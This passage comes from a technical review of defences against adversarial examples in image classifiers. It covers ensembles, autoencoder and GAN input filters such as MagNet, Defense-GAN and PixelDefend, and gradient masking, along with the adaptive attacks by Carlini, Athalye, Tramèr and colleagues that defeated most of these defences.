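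Abbasi and Gagné attacked a separate network and tested their ensemble on the resulting images. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ensemble gave most of the images it misclassified a confidence below 0.5. An ensemble of five ordinary networks gave its mistakes much higher confidence. However, Abbasi and Gagné's ensemble also gave lower confidence to some unaltered images, mainly on CIFAR-10.

An informed attacker can aim for a unanimous vote. He and colleagues summed the attack's loss over all the networks that could vote for the target digit, much as the attack on dropout uncertainty had done over random versions of one network. The attack succeeded on every MNIST image, with an average distortion of 3.87. They required the ensemble to be at least as confident in the wrong answer as it was, on average, in its answers to unaltered images. Fooling a single network under the equivalent requirement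 took a distortion of 3.65, so the other 20 networks increased the distortion needed by only 6%.

The ensemble was weakest against the mistakes it was supposed to catch, in which a digit is misclassified as one it is often mistaken for under the fast gradient sign method. The 33 attacks that targeted these mistakes needed an average distortion of only 3.06. He et al. did not test the ensemble on CIFAR-10, because networks of the published design were not accurate enough on that dataset.

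*Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020) returned to ensembles of specialists, using a simple voting rule. It reported that white-box attacks succeeded considerably less often against the specialists than against a single network or an ordinary ensemble. As with distillation, the lower success rate may only mean that the attacks were too weak.

### Three unrelated detectors

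For their last test, He and colleagues combined three of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner had already defeated individually: Gong and colleagues' separate network, Metzen and colleagues' detector on inner layers, and Feinman and colleagues' density estimate. The combined system rejected an image if any of the three flagged it.

To attack all three detectors together, they put the highest detector score into Carlini and Wagner's function G, which treats rejection as one more class. If that score is below zero, none of the detectors flags the image. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed an average distortion of 0.18, about 60% more than the 0.11 needed without any detector, but people still could not see the changes.

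He and colleagues suspected that transferability had made the attack easier. To check, they made adversarial examples that evaded one detector and tried them on the other two.

| Examples made to evade | Also evaded Gong | Also evaded Metzen | Also evaded Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen and colleagues | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman and colleagues | 21% | 18% | – |

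The density estimate added almost nothing, since nearly every image that evaded either of the other detectors evaded it too. This fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that even static attacks evade it on CIFAR-10. Each of the other two detectors caught about half of the images made to evade the other, so a combination could stop many attacks by someone who knew about only one detector. It did much less against an attacker who searched for an image that evaded all the detectors.

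He and colleagues gave no false-positive rate for the combined system. If the separate network and the inner-layer detector made independent errors at the rates Carlini and Wagner measured on CIFAR-10, the two together would reject 57% of natural images.

The study's subtitle, which says that ensembles of weak defences "are not strong", is broader than its evidence. The study tested three combinations on about 100 images from each dataset, with the specialists tested only on MNIST and the unrelated detectors only on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues accepted that someone might still find a combination that works. Some of the increases in distortion were also substantial. Feature squeezing more than tripled the distortion on MNIST, taking it above 3.81, the level at which people began to notice the changes in Carlini and Wagner's tests. It nearly tripled the distortion on CIFAR-10 as well, but from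 such a low starting point that the changes remained hard to see.

### Many weak defences instead of a few

In January 2020, Meng, Su and colleagues at the University of South Carolina argued in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong* that He and colleagues had simply combined too few defences. They put the number at fewer than three per ensemble, which is too low, since one of the ensembles joined three detectors and another had 21 networks. But nobody had yet combined dozens of different image transformations.

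The Athena system starts with an ordinary network and a list of transformations, such as rotating, shifting, blurring, compressing or adding noise. For each transformation, the defender trains a separate network on images altered in that way. The system applies each transformation to a new image, passes each result to the matching network, and then takes a majority vote or averages the outputs. The revised paper, *ATHENA* (2020), used 72 of these weak defences on MNIST and 22 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of networks, but the networks can run in parallel.

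Athena did well against attackers who knew only the undefended network. On CIFAR-100 it usually made fewer errors than adversarial training, and where it made more, the difference was 2 to 4 percentage points. Ensembles that used many kinds of transformation usually outperformed those that used only rotations or only shifts. When Meng and colleagues built ensembles from randomly chosen defences, the highest error rate against one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 50% with 2 members to 26% with 14.

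Athena was also tested against attackers who could only query the system or train a substitute. In one setting, Athena with 12 weak defences reduced the success rate of transferred adversarial examples from 72% to 60%.

The informed attacker used a greedy method, which picked a weak defence that still gave the right answer, took a fast gradient step against it, added the change to the image and checked which defences now failed. It repeated this until enough of them were wrong or the image had changed too much. Meng and colleagues measured the change as a share of the image's L2 norm. The attack fooled the majority vote on 7.4% of 500 CIFAR-100 images when the change was limited to 5%, and on 71.8% when the limit was 27.5%. On MNIST, the first version of the paper reported that accuracy fell to 6%, or to 16% when the attacker knew only part of the defence.

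Meng and colleagues did not treat these results as a defeat, because the successful attacks were slow and changed the images obviously. The strongest CIFAR-100 attack took 34 seconds per image, and the strongest MNIST attack took about ten minutes, roughly 310 times as long as an attack on the undefended network. The project's web page, *ATHENA is a Framework for Building Adversarial Defense*, argues that attackers who face larger ensembles "will eventually give up". However, ten minutes is a short time to spend on an attack if a single success is valuable.

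The large distortions may also reflect the attack more than the defence. The greedy method adds together crude one-step changes. Unlike He and colleagues' attack on the specialists, it does not search for the smallest change that fools the whole ensemble. Meng and colleagues added Feinman and colleagues' detector, which flagged 89.8% of the attacked MNIST images, but the attack was not designed to evade it.

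A second white-box attack optimised one image against all the networks at once, averaging over random transformations so that the image would still fool them after being altered. It succeeded more often as the attacker gained access to more of the networks, without needing larger changes to the image. Meng and colleagues concluded that Athena could block even a strong attacker who targeted it. But the attack averaged over small rotations, shifts and noise rather than the transformations Athena uses. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that a wider choice of transformations would make the attack stronger but require more computation.

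No other group appears to have published a test of Athena, and defenders' own adaptive tests have a poor record. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences, although nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences.

The closest outside evidence concerns the Barrage of Random Transforms, a 2019 defence that applies randomly chosen transformations in random order. Its designers claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Many of the transformations have no usable gradient, so the designers had tested the defence using approximate gradients. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that this approximation did not work and had made the defence look too strong. It repeated the test with exact gradients. Some robustness seems to remain. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational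 Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites 29% robustness on CIFAR-10 against a white-box attack designed for this defence, and counts the defence among the few that have held up at all against such attacks.

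## Autoencoders and generative models as input filters, 2017–2018

Blurring and colour reduction treat every image the same way. In 2017 and 2018, several research groups built filters that had learned what natural images look like and could move an altered image back towards a natural one. Most of these filters did very well against attacks designed for the classifier alone. Carlini and others soon defeated nearly all of the filters, and in doing so worked out why so many defences had looked stronger than they were.

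### The manifold hypothesis

A list of 784 random brightness values almost never looks like a digit. Handwritten digits differ in a limited number of ways, such as slant, stroke thickness and loop size. According to the manifold hypothesis, which Feinman and colleagues' density test already relied on, natural inputs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input has numbers. The survey *Security Matters* (2018) gives 10 or 50 dimensions as examples for MNIST. PCA is the simplest version of this idea because it fits a flat surface to the data, while autoencoders and generative models can fit a curved one.

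If attacks push images off the surface, moving them back to the nearest point on it should undo most of the damage. Suppose the surface has 50 dimensions and is nearly flat around a 784-pixel image of a 3. Projection onto the surface shortens a random change of length 2 to about √(50/784), or a quarter, of its original length, which is 0.5. But an attacker does not choose a direction at random, and projection does not shorten a change that runs along the surface.

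The defence therefore works only if the filter brings attacked images back close to the originals and the classifier correctly labels the images on the surface near each original.

### MagNet

In *MagNet*, Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen (2017) used autoencoders to reject images and to repair them. They trained the autoencoders only on natural images, so the defence did not depend on examples of any particular attack.

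MagNet first passes an image x through an autoencoder, which rebuilds it as ae(x). A detector then measures the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

An autoencoder trained on natural digits reconstructs them well and other images badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image lies far from the natural digits. On MNIST, Meng and Chen set the error threshold so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of natural images.

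For CIFAR-10 they added a second kind of detector, which compares the classifier's probabilities for the image, P, with those for the rebuilt image, Q. Feature squeezing makes a similar comparison. MagNet measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two lists agree:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ · Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ / Mᵢ), where M = (P + Q)/2

Very confident classifiers make this comparison difficult. Suppose two classes have logits of 20 and 0 for the image, and 10 and 0 for its rebuilt version. The first class has a probability above 99.99% in both cases, so the divergence is almost zero. MagNet therefore divides the logits by a constant before computing the probabilities. Dividing by 10 gives that class probabilities of 88% and 73%, which are easy to tell apart.

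If no detector rejects the image, the classifier labels the rebuilt version instead of the original. Meng and Chen call the autoencoder in this role the reformer. It corrects small changes, while the detectors catch large ones. On CIFAR-10, the combination was weakest against Carlini–Wagner attacks with a medium confidence margin, which were too strong for the reformer but still hard for the detectors to catch. It still handled more than 80% of those images correctly.

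Meng and Chen tested MagNet against ten static attacks made with full knowledge of the classifier but none of MagNet. They counted a rejected attack as a correct answer. On MNIST, accuracy was above 99% under nine of the attacks and 92% under the tenth. On CIFAR-10, it was above 75% under all ten. Under the standard L2 Carlini–Wagner attack, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 0% without MagNet and 93.7% with it. Adding MagNet lowered accuracy on natural images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites later work in which MagNet did less well against static attacks that limit the sum of all the changes to an image.

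Meng and Chen aimed to stop a "grey-box" attacker, who knows everything about the defence except its parameters, much like the limited-knowledge attacker in Carlini and Wagner's study of detectors. They did not claim that MagNet could resist a white-box attacker. When they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack through the reformer, the attack succeeded on every image.

For this they borrowed an idea from cryptography, where security depends on a secret key chosen at random. They trained eight autoencoders together and picked one at random for each use. The training loss rewards each autoencoder for differing from the average of the group:

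loss = Σᵢ MSE( x, aeᵢ(x) ) − α · Σᵢ MSE( aeᵢ(x), average of all eight )

MSE is the mean squared difference between two images, and α, set to 0.2, determines how much the differences count. Accuracy on adversarial examples made for one autoencoder was about 0% when MagNet used that autoencoder, but more than 90% when it used another. When MagNet picked an autoencoder at random, accuracy was about 81%.

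That figure is close to what random selection alone would give. An attacker who prepares for one of eight autoencoders faces it one time in eight, and seven-eighths of 92.5% is 81%. Meng and Chen did not test an attack on several autoencoders at once. They removed the detectors for this test. They also kept the attack's confidence margin at zero, which makes adversarial examples less likely to transfer. They acknowledged that their good results might only mean that existing attacks were too weak.

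### An attacker with his own autoencoders

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked MagNet under the grey-box rules that its designers had chosen. The attacker does not have the defender's autoencoders, so they trained 32 of their own and looked for one image that would get past all of them:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ ℓ( Rⱼ(x′) ) + d · Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

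Here Rⱼ is the j-th reformer and ℓ is the usual Carlini–Wagner loss, computed on the rebuilt image. Dⱼ is the j-th detector's score and τⱼ its threshold, so the last term is zero when no detector rejects the image. To leave a safety margin, Carlini and Wagner made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of natural images instead of 0.1%, and set the confidence margin to 1.

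The resulting images fooled the defender's unseen autoencoders 99% of the time on MNIST and every time on CIFAR-10. Choosing one autoencoder out of many gave little protection, because an image that fools 32 of them usually fools another too. Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout had relied on the same effect.

The note also covers APE-GAN, a filter built from a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. In APE-GAN, the generator tries to turn an attacked image into one that passes for natural. Carlini and Wagner ran their ordinary attack on the filter and classifier together, and it always succeeded.

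| Filter | Dataset | L2 distortion without filter | L2 distortion with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The increases range from 6% to 67%. The two MagNet figures are probably a little high, because Carlini and Wagner did not tune the attack's settings and expected tuning to reduce the distortion.

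They also found that APE-GAN increased the attacked images' distance from the originals by about 35% on average and made faint lines added by the attack more pronounced. A network trained to remove one attack's changes can make another attack's changes larger. Similarly, Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder made the combined system easier to attack than the classifier alone.

### Defense-GAN

An autoencoder computes its output in one pass, which gives an attacker an easy gradient to follow. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the single pass with a search. They trained a GAN whose generator G turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image that looks like the training data. All the images that G can produce form the learned surface. To filter an image x, Defense-GAN looks for the z whose image matches it best:

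z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

The classifier then labels G(z*) instead of x. Since the search can get stuck, Defense-GAN runs it from ten random starting points, with 200 gradient steps from each. The remaining difference between x and G(z*) can also be used to detect attacks, because attacked images tend to be further than clean ones from anything the generator can produce.

Samangouei and colleagues claimed that their defence was robust even against a white-box attacker who knew the random starting points. They tested four classifiers on MNIST. Under the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, accuracy was 95.6% to 98.9% with the defence and at most 33.1% without it. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy was 91.6% to 98.9% with the defence and at most 14.1% without it. In the same test, accuracy with MagNet was below 4%.

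An attacker targeting the whole system has to trace the effect of each pixel back through 200 search steps. Samangouei and colleagues presented this difficulty as a strength of the defence. They also warned that the defence depends on a well-trained GAN, and that GANs are hard to train.

### PixelDefend and the guided denoiser

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, started from a claim about probability: adversarial examples look normal to people but are very improbable as samples of the training data. They tested this with PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, row by row. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

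p(X) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Adversarial CIFAR-10 images were typically several orders of magnitude less probable than natural ones. Song and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that ranks a new image by probability among the N training images. If T of them are no more probable than the new image, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). With 50,000 training images and T = 99, the p-value is 0.2%, and the detector would probably flag the image.

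However, random noise of the same size also made images much less probable without harming the classifier in the same way, so low probability cannot fully explain the mistakes. The low probability may be a side effect of changing many pixels independently. If so, a different attack could avoid it.

PixelDefend also repairs images, which Song and colleagues called purification. It goes through the image one value at a time and replaces each with the most probable value within a fixed distance. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 out of 255 and the distance is 16, PixelDefend picks the most probable value between 84 and 116. The defender sets the distance larger than the change expected from an attack, so that the range includes the original value. Finding the most probable image overall would take too much computation, so PixelDefend uses this greedy procedure instead.

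Song and colleagues reported that purification raised accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 32% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and from 63% to 84% on Fashion-MNIST. They got their best results by combining it with adversarial training. Their attacker had the classifier's weights, but they dismissed attacking through the filter as impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and PixelDefend computes each from the ones it has already replaced, so a gradient would have to pass through thousands of successive network evaluations.

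Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, addressed a different weakness of filters. An ordinary denoiser learns to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel. It does reduce the attacker's noise, but even a tiny difference between two images can grow as it passes through the classifier's layers. Liao and colleagues therefore trained their denoiser D to match the classifier's outputs instead of the pixels:

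loss = ‖ Z( D(x′) ) − Z(x) ‖

Here x is the original image, x′ the attacked one and Z the classifier's high-level output, such as its logits. They reported much higher accuracy under white-box and black-box attacks. But their "white-box" attacker knew only the classifier. They acknowledged that Carlini and Wagner would call such attacks oblivious, and in this report's terms they were static.

### Gradient masking

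Gradient masking, which hides useful gradients from an attacker, had made defensive distillation look robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three kinds of masking that result directly from a defence's design.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step such as rounding. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, and a small change to a pixel usually alters none of them.
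- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations, where a number multiplied hundreds of times shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. Defense-GAN and PixelDefend are both of this kind.

They also listed results to expect from a sound test, and departures from these are warning signs. Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks, and white-box attacks should beat black-box ones, since a white-box attacker has more information. An attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, because it could replace the image entirely. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack has missed. If any of these expectations is not met, the attack has probably failed for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

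Defense-GAN's published results show at least two of these signs. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no limit on distortion, yet it fooled the most vulnerable model only about 30% of the time. And at ε = 0.3, one digit classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under the white-box fast gradient sign method, but only 91% to 93% when the attacker used a substitute network. More search steps raised accuracy against the white-box attacker, but accuracy against the substitute attack fell beyond a certain number of steps because the search began to reproduce the attacker's noise. The extra steps seem to have made the gradient harder to compute without making the classifier harder to fool.

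### How evaluators get round it

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues replace the troublesome step with a smooth approximation, but only when they compute the gradient. The image still passes through the real filter g and the classifier f. When working backwards from the answer to the pixels, the evaluator uses the approximation in place of g. Since a filter is supposed to leave an image almost unchanged, the simplest approximation is to pretend that it does nothing:

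∇ₓ f( g(x) ) ≈ ∇f, computed at the filtered image g(x)

A filter that rounds every pixel to black or white turns a pixel at 0.40 black. The true gradient there is zero, because 0.41 also rounds to black. The approximate gradient may show that brightening the pixel would increase the classifier's loss. An attack that follows the approximate gradient in steps of 0.01 passes 0.5 after eleven steps, and the pixel flips to white. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at any one step, but it leads in a useful direction over many steps.

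The attack works better when it runs the real filter on the forward pass and uses the approximation only on the backward pass. When it used the approximation in both directions, it failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

A randomised defence needs a different remedy. If t is a random transformation, such as resizing the image by an unpredictable amount, the attacker wants an image that fools the classifier on average. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so an evaluator can estimate it from k random draws:

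∇ₓ average of f( t(x) ) ≈ ( ∇ₓ f( t₁(x) ) + … + ∇ₓ f( t_k(x) ) ) / k

To attack a randomised defence, an evaluator makes new random draws at every step. One such defence randomly resizes and pads ImageNet photographs. Its designers tested it with an attack prepared for a small, fixed set of random choices, and considered an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible". Their attack overfitted to the small set and left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues made fresh draws at each step and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

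### What was left under attack

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 ICLR conference with claims, but no proof, of robustness against white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients.

| Method | Kind of masking | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image | shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
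| Detector based on distances to neighbours | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Randomly switching off units | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| A faster variant of adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

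The figures are not all comparable. Most are for attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.031, about 8/255, but the faster variant of adversarial training was tested at only half that limit, and two of the defences were tested under L2 limits. The neighbour-based detector's designers had proposed it more as a way to study adversarial examples than as a defence.

The reported accuracy of PixelDefend on its own was 46% at this limit. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by computing the gradient as if purification left the image unchanged. When they put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network, the combination was no more robust than the network alone.

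The denoiser failed for a simpler reason. It is an ordinary neural network with no random choices and nothing to mask its gradients, so Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, could run standard PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. This reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0% at a limit of only 4/255 and produced any wrong label they chose. They also tested Pixel Deflection, which randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. They had to approximate one step that has no gradient, but accuracy again fell to 0%, and 97% of the attacks produced the chosen label.

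Athalye and Carlini did not count the denoiser's success against static attacks as useful security, since many older defences had achieved the same.

### Adversarial examples on the learned surface

Most of these attacks exploited the first of the two conditions for a filter to work, since the filters did not bring attacked images back close enough to the originals. A better filter might fix that. To see whether a perfect one would be enough, Athalye and colleagues searched for adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce. They varied z instead of the pixels:

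minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ( G(z) )

Every image in this search lies on the learned surface, so a perfect projection would leave it unchanged. The gradient also passes through the generator only once, which avoids the long search that had made the gradient vanish. The attack found an adversarial example for every digit, with an average distortion only 46% above the 1.45 required for the undefended classifier. The classifier therefore makes mistakes on the surface, close to natural digits, and no filter that returns images to that surface can correct them.

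These images did not defeat the real Defense-GAN, however. Its search is imperfect and usually returns a slightly different image from the one it was given, even if that image was already on the surface, and this small change was enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the search by approximating its gradient, as they had for PixelDefend, and succeeded 45% of the time. The successful attacks needed distortions of up to 0.0051 per pixel, or about 4 for a whole digit, slightly more than the level at which people began to notice changes in Carlini and Wagner's earlier tests.

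Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven masked defences to survive in part, more because of an error in its search than because of its theory. The 55% figure dates from 2018 and applies only to MNIST, because Defense-GAN was not accurate enough on CIFAR-10 to be worth testing.

A generator can draw shapes that nobody would write, so an image on its surface is not necessarily natural. The attack therefore does not refute the manifold hypothesis itself, but it does show that a learned surface and an ordinary classifier are not enough for a defence. The same two conditions apply to the diffusion models that researchers began to use for purification in 2022.

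If the classifier makes mistakes on outputs the generator can produce, the classifier has to change as well as the filter. Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues reached this conclusion independently in late 2017. According to Athalye and colleagues, Ilyas's group developed a defence nearly identical to Defense-GAN, found it vulnerable to the same search over the generator's input z, and added adversarial training to make it more robust. Athalye and colleagues did not test that version.

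## Ensembles trained to disagree, 2018–2022

Besides adversarial training, a defender can change the classifier by training several networks together so that they make different mistakes. The twelve networks that Goodfellow and colleagues combined in 2014 differed only in the random choices made in training, and the specialists in the ensemble that He and colleagues defeated differed in the classes each learned. From about 2018, researchers made disagreement part of the training objective.

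### How much disagreement is worth

Linear classifiers illustrate what such training could achieve. Suppose k linear classifiers all label an image correctly. Each gives the image a score of 1 and has a weight vector wᵢ of length 1, which is also the gradient of its score. The cosine of the angle between any two weight vectors is r, so r is 1 if the classifiers are identical and 0 if their gradients are at right angles. An attacker can fool any single classifier by changing the image by a vector of length 1.

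A change δ that fools all of them must lower every score by at least 1, so wᵢ·δ ≤ −1 for each i. Adding up the k conditions gives s·δ ≤ −k, where s is the sum of the weight vectors. By the distance formula for a single linear classifier, δ must then be at least k/‖s‖ long. The squared length of s contains k terms equal to 1 and k(k − 1) terms equal to r:

‖s‖² = k + k(k − 1)r = k(1 + (k − 1)r)

The smallest change that fools all k models therefore has length

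k/‖s‖ = √( k / (1 + (k − 1)r) )

A change in the opposite direction to s does this, because it lowers every score by the same amount. The result is the same if the ensemble averages its members' scores.

| Cosine r | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | No limit on number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 2.29 | 3.03 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
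| 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Fooling ten models whose gradients are at right angles (r = 0) takes about three times as much distortion as fooling one. At r = 0.5, ten models increase the required distortion by only 35%, and adding more models cannot raise that increase above 41%. A majority vote is weaker because the attacker needs to fool only six of the ten models, which at r = 0 takes 2.45 times the distortion needed for one.

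The angle between gradients can be a misleading guide to how hard an ensemble is to attack under an L-infinity limit, which most of the tests below used. If each of ten models reads a different tenth of the pixels, their gradients are at right angles, and an L2 attacker needs 3.16 times as much distortion to fool all ten as to fool one. But an attacker who may change every pixel by ε can change all ten groups of pixels at once, and needs no larger ε than for a single model.

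A more optimistic calculation treats the models' failures as independent. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the failure rate of a majority vote then falls exponentially as models are added. If an attack fools each model 30% of the time, it fools a vote of three 21.6% of the time and a vote of eleven 7.8% of the time. Independence may be a reasonable assumption when the attack was developed using some other model. An attacker who knows the whole ensemble looks for inputs on which its members fail together, so their failures are no longer independent.

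### Three ways to make networks differ

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to make networks disagree about the wrong answers while agreeing on the right one. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), trains the networks together and adds a reward to the usual objective:

reward = α · H(average prediction) + β · log V²

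H is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many classes. To compute V, the method takes each network's probabilities for the wrong classes, scales the list to length 1, and measures the volume that the lists span. For two networks, V² is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. Without the entropy term, the networks would give the right class a probability of 1, leaving no probability to distribute differently among the wrong classes.

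Given a picture of a dog, each of three networks might ideally give "dog" a probability of 0.7. The first would divide the remaining 0.3 among car, frog and ship, the second among plane, truck and cat, and the third among bird, deer and horse. Pang and colleagues hoped that an attack on one network would then rarely work on the others. But the reward acts on the networks' answers to training images and does not directly control how those answers change when an attacker alters the image.

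They tested three ResNet-20s, convolutional networks with 20 layers, on CIFAR-10. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual limit, ADP raised accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4%. The error on unaltered images fell slightly, from 6.78% to 6.56%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy at the same limit rose less, from 11.7% to 18.3%.

Verma and Swami used error-correcting codes to give each network a different task. Each network classifies whether an image belongs to a random group of classes, such as cats, ships and frogs. Every class has its own sequence of correct outputs, and the ensemble picks the class whose sequence is closest to the networks' actual outputs. If every pair of sequences differs in at least five places, the ensemble can tolerate two wrong outputs. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

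*EMPIR* (2020) combined networks that store their numbers with different precision. Its CIFAR-10 ensemble had one ordinary network and two that rounded their internal signals to 2 bits, or four possible values. One of the two stored its weights in 4 bits and the other in 2. The low-precision networks were supposed to add robustness, and the ordinary one was supposed to add accuracy. The ensemble chose its answer by majority vote.

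### The adaptive attacks of 2020

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested all three designs in their study of thirteen defences, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They chose defences that had passed review at one of three leading machine learning conferences and that each illustrated a different idea. All the designers had claimed robustness against white-box attackers.

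Pang and colleagues tested ADP using PGD with ten steps of ε/10 each. An attack that starts from the original image and takes such steps can move a pixel to the edge of the permitted range only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues defeated ADP by gradually strengthening the same attack against the published networks.

| Attack at ε = 0.01 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As published | 48% |
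| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

Pang and colleagues tested the ensemble against many attacks, but the three main iterative ones were so similar that when one failed, the others were likely to fail too. A different attack starts from an image far from the original that the ensemble already misclassifies, and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

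The published figures had shown signs of trouble. PGD was slightly less effective than the same attack without the random starting point, which suggested that neither had converged. Under that simpler attack at ε = 0.02, the ADP ensemble was 31.0% accurate and an adversarially trained ensemble only 27.8%. It would be surprising for networks that had never trained on an attack to do better than networks that had. Under PGD, however, the adversarially trained ensemble did better.

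The error-correcting codes had a clearer warning sign, because Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. At that limit an attacker can make every image an identical uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes. Verma and Swami had nevertheless taken the fall in accuracy at large ε as evidence that their defence was not masking gradients.

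Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to rounding errors in the code, which made the gradient inaccurate. The code mapped each network's output to the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, computed a softmax and took another logarithm. When they removed the unnecessary steps and used Carlini and Wagner's loss, accuracy fell below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, then reduced it to below 5%.

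EMPIR's designers had attacked the whole ensemble, approximating the gradient through the rounding, and 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1 left 13.5% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at less than a third of that distortion. A simple loss on the averaged probabilities was enough, although they had expected to need a better one because a majority vote requires only two of the three networks to be wrong.

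The designers' own tests were too weak to reveal these failures. The papers on error-correcting codes and EMPIR contained no explicit adaptive evaluation. The attacks used to test ADP had full access to the ensemble but stopped too early. In each case, the tools for a stronger attack already existed.

Adaptive tests had become much more common, from almost none of the defences in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study to a third of those examined in 2018 and nearly all of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues examined. But many designers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own, and others had used a loss function that could reach its best value without the attack succeeding. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, and that simple attacks aimed at the most important part of a defence often work best.

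One of the other defences compressed each image to its largest frequency components, much as PCA keeps the components with the most variance. Its designers had tested it only on adversarial examples made for the classifier without compression. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression and the classifier together, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

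Tramèr and colleagues allowed that some version of the underlying ideas might improve robustness. They had shown that the evidence for the thirteen defences was inadequate, and that most of them added no robustness.

### Pulling the gradients apart

The formula for linear models suggests a more direct method than ADP, which is to reduce r itself. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, computed the cosine between the loss gradients of every pair of networks and penalised high values:

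GAL = log Σ exp( cos(∇ₓL_a , ∇ₓL_b) ), summed over all pairs a, b

The most closely aligned pair contributes most to this gradient alignment loss, so training mainly separates that pair. The networks also needed a different activation function, the rule that turns each unit's input into its output. The usual function outputs zero for every negative input, which left many zeros in the gradients and little for training to adjust.

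Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed protection only against attacks transferred from other models, and tested only those. Their method is limited against a white-box attacker because it measures gradients only at natural images and slightly noisy copies of them, and a network's gradient can change direction a short distance from those points.

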